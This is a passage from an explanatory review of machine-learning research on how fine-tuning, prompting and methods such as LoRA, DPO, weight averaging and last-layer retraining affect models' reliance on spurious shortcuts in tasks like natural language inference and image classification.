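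The fine-tuned models did produce labels, and the table gives their F1 scores on 1,000 test items from SNLI and 1,000 from the first round of ANLI. F1 combines the share of a label's items that the model identifies with how often the model is right when it uses that label. With three equally common labels, random guessing would score about 33.

| Training data | SNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 SNLI items | 91.3 | 36.3 |
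| 42,000 SNLI items | 89.4 | 33.5 |
| 25,000 SNLI and 17,000 ANLI items | 88.9 | 58.6 |
| 17,000 ANLI items | 70.0 | 56.4 |

Replacing 17,000 of the 42,000 SNLI training items with ANLI items lowered the model's SNLI score by 0.4 points and raised its ANLI score by 25 points. Ryu and Nakajima concluded that the model trained only on SNLI relied heavily on artifacts, which they had expected GPT-3's size to prevent. They also concluded that adding adversarial examples reduced this reliance.

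### A low ANLI score has more than one explanation

As with prompted GPT-3, the low ANLI score may reflect missing skills rather than reliance on a shortcut. One ANLI passage describes a massacre of "twenty-four unarmed Union soldiers", and the hypothesis gives the number as 25. The SNLI-trained model answered "entailment". It may have relied on the overlap between the two texts, or it may have failed to compare the numbers.

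Ryu and Nakajima examined 100 items that the model got right only when its training included ANLI. Of these, 21 required numerical reasoning and 13 required inferences about word meanings. This suggests that ANLI taught the model skills it had little chance to learn from captions, which is useful but different from removing a shortcut.

The gain may also come partly from ANLI's own artifacts. Nie and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 51% on the first round, not far below the 58.6% reached by Curie, which also saw the passages. Ryu and Nakajima suspected that the model trained only on ANLI had learned artifacts, because it did much worse on SNLI. Testing the models on the SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong would have shown more directly whether the added ANLI data helped.

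Ryu and Nakajima's hypothesis-only experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned Curie on SNLI hypotheses without the premises and found "suspiciously high performance", in line with the 67% accuracy that Gururangan and colleagues had obtained from a simple classifier in 2018. A lack of reasoning skill cannot explain this result, because the hypothesis alone does not contain the answer. Curie, a much larger pretrained model, had evidently learned the same kind of clue as the classifier. As with the classifier, the result does not show how much Curie used these clues when it could also read the premise. The pair tried to find out by adding negations and purpose clauses to hypotheses by hand, which changed some predictions, but they did not count how many.

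### Training GPT-3 on a perfectly misleading cue

Researchers can measure reliance on a shortcut more precisely if they create the shortcut themselves. For *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) chose 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant cue predicted the label perfectly. In one version of a task about offensive social media posts, for example, all 500 offensive posts were longer than the median and all 500 inoffensive ones were shorter. The 500 test items came from the ordinary dataset, which did not have this link.

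The researchers used four cues: the length of the text, a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters that a program had formed by grouping the texts by content. They fine-tuned each model in two ways. In the standard version, the model learned to produce only the label. In the other, it learned to write a short explanation before the label, such as "Snowsuits are too thick to be worn in hot weather".

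The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Davinci lost when fine-tuned on data with the cue rather than without it. The first number is for standard fine-tuning and the second is for fine-tuning with explanations. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Cue | Which sentence makes sense? (ComVE) | Is the claim true? (CREAK) | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? (e-SNLI) | Is the post offensive? (SBIC) |
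|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.6 / 6.2 | 23.8 / 4.8 | 21.8 / 13.0 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| Present tense | 3.4 / 2.6 | 9.6 / 4.8 | 15.6 / 2.6 | 0.4 / −2.4 |
| Plural noun | 0.2 / 1.0 | 12.0 / 7.8 | 22.6 / 3.8 | 5.0 / −5.6 |
| Cluster | 11.4 / 5.8 | 15.0 / 6.4 | 21.0 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 3.2 |

Length did the most damage under standard fine-tuning. It lowered scores by 20 points on average, compared with 14 for the cluster, 10 for the plural noun and 7 for the present tense. Individual results are less certain than they look, because the paper gives the standard loss for the present tense on e-SNLI as 15.6 points in one place and 5.8 in another.

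The training data contained no counterexamples, so the rule Davinci followed depended on its prior, and this evidently varied by task. Its accuracy on ComVE fell by only about 5 points on average, but the length cue reduced its accuracy on offensive posts to 50.4%, which is chance.

Explanations cut the average loss from 12.8 to 4.7 points. They give the model evidence about the rule as well as the label, since an explanation about snowsuits has nothing to do with the number of words. But their content accounts for only part of the improvement. When Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same label, so the explanations no longer fitted the text, accuracy on CREAK and e-SNLI was still about 3 points higher than without explanations, compared with about 10 points higher with the right ones. Explanations written by GPT-3 worked nearly as well as those written by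 people.

The method is mainly useful when the cue is strong. On e-SNLI, explanations helped only when the correlation between the cluster cue and the label exceeded about 0.8. Training on more data also made the cue more harmful. In tests on ComVE and SBIC, standard fine-tuning was 1 point ahead of fine-tuning with explanations at 1,000 examples, but 8.4 points behind at 4,000. This supports Brown and colleagues' worry about large, narrow datasets, where adding examples that all fit the shortcut only strengthens it.

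### Larger GPT-3 models resisted the cues better

Ludan and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller GPT-3 models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks and, where there was a cue, over the four cues.

| Model, with size as given in the study | Standard, no cue | Standard, with cue | Explanations, no cue | Explanations, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (2.7 billion) | 79.7% | 56.0% | 66.5% | 57.8% |
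| Babbage (6.7 billion) | 83.2% | 58.7% | 76.8% | 63.8% |
| Curie (13 billion) | 86.4% | 64.6% | 81.3% | 73.1% |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 88.0% | 75.2% | 86.2% | 81.5% |

With standard fine-tuning on the same number of examples, larger models were more accurate when a cue was present. The cue lowered accuracy by 23.7 points for Ada, 24.5 for Babbage, 21.8 for Curie and 12.8 for Davinci, so the drop did not shrink steadily with size. Much of Davinci's advantage comes from ComVE, where it lost 5 points and the smaller models lost about 30. Still, the trend is evidence against the idea that a more expressive model must exploit a narrow dataset more. Larger pretrained models seem to learn the intended rule more easily.

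Explanations also reduced Ada's accuracy loss from 23.7 to 8.7 points, but mostly because its accuracy without a cue fell by 13 points. Its accuracy with a cue rose by less than 2 points. Small models probably wrote poor explanations and then chose labels to match.

Ludan and colleagues also briefly compare fine-tuning with prompting. Given ten examples in a prompt, Davinci scored 54.0% on ComVE, 67.5% on CREAK, 59.0% on e-SNLI and 72.0% on SBIC. After standard fine-tuning on data with a perfect cue, it averaged 91.9%, 69.1%, 71.4% and 68.4% respectively. Even with badly flawed training data, fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than prompting on three of the four tasks. This partly reflects how weak few-shot prompting of the original GPT-3 was, and it may not hold for later models, which follow instructions far better.

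### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

Developers now fine-tune models in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a given response, as in the experiments above. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, with the original model's probabilities as a reference. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single responses marked good or bad, with a formula based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses.

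In 2025, Shuieh and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built flaws into either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Some flaws added an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to the good responses. Others restricted the training set, for instance to arithmetic problems with answers between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy on broader test sets, averaged over the three models, first with 10% of examples flawed and then with 90%.

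| Task and flaw | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document, certain words in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Questions about a document, a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
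| Questions about a document, answers only in its later part | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document, "no answer" always preferred | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
| Following instructions, a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% | 38.4 → 39.9% |

In two further instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so these reveal little about robustness.

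DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic, and SFT did better on documents unless the flaw was severe. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task, but their training settings could also explain the results. They trained the SFT models for three passes through the data and the others for one, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for SFT was about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. SFT may therefore have changed the models much more, for better or worse, and DPO and KTO may look stable because they changed them less.

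The rows where accuracy stays flat are also weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because accuracy reveals a shortcut only if it causes errors. A model that has learned to put an unnecessary date in every answer has picked up the shortcut, but its answers can still be correct. The "no answer" flaw does cause errors, because a model that adopts it stops answering. Larger size did not protect against this flaw under SFT. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, a larger drop than for either smaller model.

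### How one inserted date can decide the answer

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper than changing all the weights. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only A and B. The number r, called the rank, sets how flexible the correction can be. Full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million numbers in this matrix, whereas LoRA adjusts 8,192 at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64.

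Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted irrelevant tokens, such as dates, country names or web formatting code, into training examples of one class only. In their simplest test, they inserted a single date at a random position in every training example of that class, and then a date into all 25,000 test items, whatever their class. The model based its answers almost entirely on the date instead of the text, assigning 24,686 items to the class that had carried dates in training. When they put the dates in the other class's training examples instead, the model assigned 24,488 items to that class. A baseline model had split the items 14,003 to 10,997.

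A higher rank, which makes the correction more flexible, can strengthen or weaken a model's reliance on a shortcut, depending on how heavily the data was altered. When one token was inserted into half of the examples of a class, a higher rank increased reliance on it in the model tested. When inserted tokens made up a tenth of the text in those examples, a higher rank usually reduced reliance on them. For a 22-million-parameter model on film reviews, the advantage from having the tokens in the test items fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

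Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that larger models do not help, citing a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with an advantage of 12.3 points. Their other results on film reviews are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. At rank 1, the advantage was 20.1 points for the smallest model but only 1.4 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and less than 1 for one with 8 billion. These small advantages don't show that the Llama models ignored the tokens, however, because the tokens agreed with the correct label in these tests. A model that classifies 95% of unaltered reviews correctly can gain at most 5 points from such tokens. Putting tokens in the wrong class, as in the test with dates, is a fairer way to compare models of different ability.

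Cleaning the data only partly helped. Paraphrasing the texts with a language model reduced the success of deliberate manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8% in one test, but names and dates often remained because they looked like part of the content. In the later thesis *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) found a similar pattern with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. In models that process images and text, however, spurious features shown only in the prompt did not create a consistent shortcut. This agrees with the argument for prompting, at least for this kind of model.

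### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned on biased data

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026) comes closest to the comparison that the GPT-3 paper left out, although with much smaller models. Matton, Picard and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each one without examples, fine-tuned it on biased data, and separately fine-tuned it on balanced data.

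In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. In the biased training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions ended with "I think this solution is incorrect", compared with 5% of the correct ones. In the other task, the models read a biography and decided whether the person was an attorney or a paralegal. In the biased training data for this task, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women.

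They then tested the models with the same link between cue and label, with no link, and with the link reversed. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a score near 0 means the ranking is almost completely backwards. The fine-tuned models here learned to predict only the label.

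| Task and method | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, prompted | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Maths, fine-tuned on biased data | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Maths, fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, prompted | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on biased data | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

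The occupation results support Brown and colleagues' argument. The prompted models' performance hardly changed when the link between gender and occupation reversed, but the same models did worse than chance after fine-tuning on biased data. Prompting gave no such protection on maths, where the models' answers followed the stated opinion even without task training, so fine-tuning could do little further harm.

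Fine-tuning on balanced data beat prompting on both tasks whenever the cue was unhelpful. Fine-tuning on moderately biased data could also beat prompting. When 75% of attorneys in the training data were men and 75% of paralegals were women, the fine-tuned models scored 0.837 on occupations with that link reversed, while the prompted models scored no higher than 0.814 in any of the three tests. Very strong bias made fine-tuning risky, so a developer who can remove it has a good reason to fine-tune.

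### Why a model that fits biased data uses the cue

Using gender is statistically correct for a model that fits its training data well. Suppose that, ignoring gender, a biography's content gives odds of 4 to 1 that the person is an attorney. If gender and content are independent within each occupation, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by P(woman | attorney) / P(woman | paralegal) for a woman. In the biased data this ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the odds that she is an attorney become 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. For a man whose biography is otherwise the same, the odds become 76 to 1, a probability of 99%.

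Matton and colleagues use this structure to correct a model without retraining it. Another language model rewrites each biography as being about a man and about a woman. The fine-tuned model classifies both versions, and they average the two probabilities. In the example, both people now get 58%. This is lower than the 80% that the content supports, but they prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with fixed weights ranks people in the same order as the best predictor that ignores gender.

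Averaging raised the AUROC of the fine-tuned models from 0.378 to 0.945 on occupations with the link reversed, as high as with balanced training. The biased models had therefore learned to recognise the occupations from the content but gave more weight to gender, much like the networks that Izmailov and colleagues studied. On maths, averaging reached only 0.676, compared with 0.791 from balanced training, so in that case the biased data had also limited what the models learned. The method works only for a shortcut that the user already knows about and can edit out of the text.

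### Clinical predictions without task-specific fine-tuning

A model can rely on irrelevant features even without being fine-tuned on the task. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B, which had general instruction training but none on their clinical task, to decide whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing only a word for the patient's gender, which they considered irrelevant to these diagnoses. The answer changed for 9.7% of summaries on gout, 35.1% on diabetes and 53.5% on hypertension. Some of these decisions may have been so close that any small change of wording could have changed the answer, so the rates are an upper limit on the effect of gender itself.

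Sakib and colleagues' correction doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. It tracks which answer the model favours at successive layers of the network, and uses the change between an early layer and the final one to decide whether to strengthen that preference, oppose it or leave it alone. It corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Over all 16 diseases, it reduced the share of answers that changed with gender only from 25.1% to 21.5%. That share fell to 38.0% for hypertension, but rose by more than 3 points for two diseases.

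## How does fine-tuning lose robustness, and how can it be kept?

Fine-tuning can make a model rely on a shortcut that it hardly used when prompted. Matton and colleagues saw this with occupations after deliberately biasing the training data. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary MNLI, QQP and SNLI data in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021). They tested RoBERTa-large on challenge sets at several stages, from zero-shot prompting to fine-tuning on 512 examples per label.

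RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so each NLI item became the premise, a question mark, a blank and the hypothesis. The model's answer was whichever of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" was most probable in the blank. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct word without changing the task, so differences between the scores before and after come from the training.

The table gives zero-shot scores and the median scores after fine-tuning on five random samples. The Scramble Test is a challenge set for SNLI with pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The QQP and PAWS scores are F1, so they can't be compared with the PAWS accuracies of other models.

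| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned with 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

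Ordinary fine-tuning raised MNLI accuracy by 33 points but lowered HANS accuracy by 8. The HANS errors fit a shortcut that treats word overlap as a sign of entailment. When the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, accuracy rose to 100% on entailed pairs and fell below 10% on non-entailed ones.

The zero-shot model was only modestly robust to begin with, since guessing gives 50% on HANS. BERT-large was even less robust, and its HANS accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.0%. These results support Brown and colleagues' warning about fine-tuning, but the zero-shot model isn't a good alternative, because it got almost half of the ordinary MNLI items wrong.

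### Penalising changes to the weights

Utama and colleagues regard the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys an ability that a network already had. To limit it, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_task is the usual fine-tuning loss, θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θᵢ* is its pretrained value. The number λ, set to 5,000, controls the strength of the penalty. Because the differences are squared, one large change adds more to the penalty than many small ones with the same total. The balance α rises during training and reaches one half after 60% of the steps, so the emphasis shifts from the penalty to the task loss.

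An earlier version of this method penalises changes to weights more heavily when those weights matter more to the original task. Estimating their importance requires samples of the original training data, so Utama and colleagues used a simpler version that penalises changes to all weights equally.

The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. On PAWS, it recovered only a third of the points lost. It helped most at around 32 examples per label and less as the training set grew, so it may do little for a model fine-tuned on all of MNLI.

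Freezing part of the network was less reliable. Freezing the first 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers brought HANS accuracy almost back to its zero-shot level, but MNLI accuracy dropped by 8 points and the Scramble Test score was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing only six layers lowered HANS accuracy to 52.9%.

Both methods assume that the pretrained weights are worth keeping. If a model has learned a stereotype from web text, a penalty on changing its weights will tend to preserve the stereotype too.

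### How a new output layer distorts features

Developers often replace a pretrained network's output layer before fine-tuning, because the original layer predicts words or categories other than those the new task needs. The new layer starts with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how this can damage what the rest of the network has learned.

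They analysed a simplified network with two layers. The lower layer, B, turns an input x into features, and the output layer, v, combines these into a prediction, v · Bx. If the correct answer is y, the error is e = y − v · Bx. A training step on this example changes B by an amount proportional to

e · v xᵀ.

A random output layer produces large errors at first, and these cause large changes in B even if its features were already good. The changes affect the features of only some inputs. If an input u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the features of u do not change. The output layer adapts to the altered features of the training inputs, so it does not fit the unaltered features of u.

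Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂) and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The output layer only has to multiply this feature by 2, but its weight starts at 0. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0.

If the developer trains only the output layer, its weight becomes 2 and every prediction is correct. If the developer trains both layers in very small steps, the output weight ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.6x₁ + x₂. The model still predicts the training examples correctly, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

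Cohen-Wang and colleagues' proof relies on the same fact, but in their one-layer model it favours pretraining. With two layers, the pretrained features for such inputs can remain but still give wrong answers because the output layer has changed.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the new output layer first, with the other weights frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network. The errors are already small when the second stage begins, so the features change little. They tested this method on ten combinations of training and test images. In one, the bears in the training images were black bears and sloth bears, and those in the test images were brown bears and polar bears.

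| Method | Accuracy on familiar kinds of images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Training the output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions were close reproductions of the original test sets, so they contained little that was unfamiliar. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

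They also measured how far the features moved. In the bear experiment, full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, perhaps because unfamiliar animals still share most of their visual properties with familiar ones. When they trained the output layer first, the features moved about a twentieth as far.

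However, a random output layer can't be the main reason for RoBERTa's decline on HANS. Utama and colleagues kept the original output layer in their main experiment, and the model's score still fell by 7.8 points. Replacing the layer lowered it by another 2.2 points. The theory also concerns inputs unlike the training data, whereas a shortcut can fail on familiar kinds of inputs too, such as the counterexamples in MNLI itself.

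### Averaging the original and the fine-tuned weights

Developers can also repair some of the damage after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged each weight of the original model with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. At α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running the original.

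They worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image zero-shot by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on five related collections, which include sketches, sculptures, and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

| CLIP | ImageNet | Average of the five other collections |
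|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model did better than both of the models it was averaged from, on ImageNet and on the other collections. CLIP's fine-tuning started from its zero-shot classifier, so this is a second case in which robustness declined without a random output layer.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random weights typically gives a network no better than an untrained one. Here, the fine-tuned model started from the original one, and accuracy stayed high at every point on the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues don't fully explain why.

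The effect of averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' weights is easier to explain when only the output layer is fine-tuned, because it is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. In this case, the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model was more confident on the shifted images. When the two disagreed, the average therefore tended to follow whichever model was better suited to the image.

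Wortsman and colleagues also tried a penalty on moving the weights, like the one used for RoBERTa, but it did not match the best averaged models at any strength they tested. When they fine-tuned without such a remedy, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who tested only on ordinary images would have had no reason to prefer the more robust learning rate.

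These experiments cover only image classification, and the test sets don't isolate a shortcut. Averaging might weaken a shortcut that a language model learned from MNLI, but the CLIP results don't show this.

### Useful features can survive in a model that ignores them

A fine-tuned model that follows a shortcut may still represent what it needs for the correct answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this with pictures of birds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on data in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background, and its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, this accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained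 with balanced backgrounds.

The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a small balanced dataset. Izmailov and colleagues later used the same procedure to measure what networks had learned.

The table shows the results for networks trained on the standard, biased datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, women, Muslims or Black people.

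| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI, negation | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it reflects the mix of groups in the training data, where the shortcut usually works. The gain was much smaller on the two language tasks than on CelebA. On MNLI, the worst group remained more than seven points below the average, so poor weighting in the last layer explains only part of the problem there.

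Useful features don't always reach a network's last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck. The digit was a much simpler cue than the vehicle. Retraining the last layer could not fully recover the distinction between cars and trucks when the digit predicted the label perfectly, but it could when the digit was wrong in 1% of the training images. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can also discard useful information before its last layer. They retrained classifiers on features selected from all layers and significantly improved accuracy in the worst group on several standard datasets.

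Special training methods may also work mainly by changing the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced data, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. In some experiments, accuracy in the worst group fell late in training, but retraining the last layer restored it, because the networks had kept the relevant features and had only come to weight them badly.

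This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning distorts features, because the two results concern different inputs. Kumar and colleagues tested on new kinds of images, whereas the Waterbirds test uses familiar birds and backgrounds in rare combinations. A network can represent those combinations well and still do badly on sketches.

Last-layer retraining requires someone to know the shortcut and collect balanced examples. It also shows why preserving the pretrained model isn't always the right goal. BERT, for example, learned to recognize entailment mostly from the same MNLI training that made it rely on negation.

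### How much of the gain from broader pretraining is lost?

Broader pretraining can reduce reliance on spurious features, but fine-tuning can then undo some of the improvement. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) measured both effects in image models in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. Their test set has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Each photograph shows the feature without the object it usually accompanies, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. For the feeder, the score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a photograph of a hummingbird than to one of a feeder without one. The overall score is the average over all 100 features.

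They compared models trained only on the standard ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, with models pretrained on a larger version with about 21,000.

| Training | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet only | 0.850 | 0.803 |
| Larger ImageNet only | 0.931 | 0.943 |
| Larger ImageNet, then fine-tuning on the standard one | 0.917 | 0.910 |

Fine-tuning removed about 17% of the gain for ViT-B and 24% for ConvNeXt-L. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude from the ViT-B result that fine-tuning "does not hurt much", which is fair, since most of the gain remained.

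Even here, some of the loss could come from the shorter list of categories available after fine-tuning, and the networks may not have forgotten anything. For example, the larger ImageNet has a category for bird feeders that the standard one lacks. A model pretrained on the larger set can classify an empty feeder correctly, but after fine-tuning it has to choose among 1,000 categories that are all wrong.

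### Do more examples and longer training help or hurt?

Utama and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large became less accurate on HANS when fine-tuned on more examples. But Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base improved on HANS with longer training, and Mosbach and colleagues found that large OPT models improved with more examples. The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Largest MNLI training set | Counterexamples to word overlap | Accuracy on HANS |
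|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 354 million parameters | 1,536 | about 3 | Falls with more examples |
| Tu and colleagues | BERT-base, 110 million | 392,702 | 727 | Rises until about the tenth epoch |
| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT, 125 million to 30 billion | 128 | probably none | Rises with more examples in larger models only |

The counterexample figures for the small training sets are estimates that assume random samples contain counterexamples at the same rate as the full dataset, where Tu and colleagues counted 727. Mosbach and colleagues trained OPT without neutral pairs, and under this assumption the chance of any counterexample among 128 such examples is about one in six.

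Model size can't explain the difference between the first two studies, because Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. With a new output layer in both cases, it scored 52.6% on HANS after training on 1,536 examples and 77.1% after training on all of MNLI. Its zero-shot score was 62.6%, so accuracy on HANS seems to fall at first and then recover as the training set grows. A small sample contains many pairs that fit the overlap rule and hardly any that contradict it, whereas the full dataset has hundreds of counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest overlap, accuracy fell to near chance, which supports this explanation. Neither study tested sizes between 1,536 examples and the full dataset, so it is unclear where the recovery begins.

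The studies also used different starting points. Tu and colleagues began with a random output layer and measured accuracy from the first epoch on, so their rising curve shows improvement relative to an early stage of fine-tuning, not relative to the zero-shot model. BERT may have lost some of its robustness before the first measurement.

The number of training steps could also explain this, because a larger dataset usually means more steps. Utama and colleagues tested this by training on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 epochs and on 512 per label for up to nine. In both cases, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs dropped at once and stayed low. After the same number of steps, the model trained on 32 examples per label did better on HANS than the one trained on 512. The number of examples therefore mattered more than the number of steps, at least in this range. But nine epochs on 1,536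 examples amount to only about 1,700 steps, while BERT-base took more than 12,000 in each epoch on MNLI. Very long training on a small sample might still help, although a model can learn little about counterexamples from a sample that contains only three.

Counterexamples can't explain why the OPT models improved, since the models probably saw none. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the improvement to model size, which fits their results, because all OPT models had the same pretraining data and only the larger ones improved. Size could also explain why RoBERTa-large did not improve, since the smallest OPT models, which are about its size or smaller, didn't either. However, Mosbach and colleagues did not fine-tune a larger RoBERTa, and the two families were also pretrained differently.

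Larger models could also improve without counterexamples if they apply the intended rule more reliably than the overlap rule. The overlap rule fails on some ordinary MNLI items too, for example when an entailed hypothesis uses a synonym. This explanation would fit the size effect, but none of the three studies tested it.

A model's robustness before fine-tuning may also matter. RoBERTa-large had some zero-shot robustness to lose, whereas most prompted OPT models scored near chance on HANS. That could explain why fine-tuning did little harm to OPT, but not why it helped the larger models.

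Checkpoint selection affects the scores but doesn't explain the trend. In their main analysis of larger training sets, Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on HANS, but the larger models also improved when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on ordinary items. The choice of test items doesn't explain the trend either, because Mosbach and colleagues used the same rearranged-word items on which Utama and colleagues saw the sharpest decline.

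Longer training did not always help OPT. With 16 MNLI examples, the last checkpoint typically did poorly on HANS, even for models that had done better earlier in the same run. When a handful of examples all fit the shortcut, more steps can only fit those examples more closely. This is compatible with BERT's late improvement on the full dataset, where it had time to learn from hundreds of counterexamples. Mosbach and colleagues also cite a study by Bandel and coworkers in which models that fill in blanks, like BERT and RoBERTa, did well on HANS after enough steps on a full dataset.

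## Can a prompt introduce shortcuts of its own?

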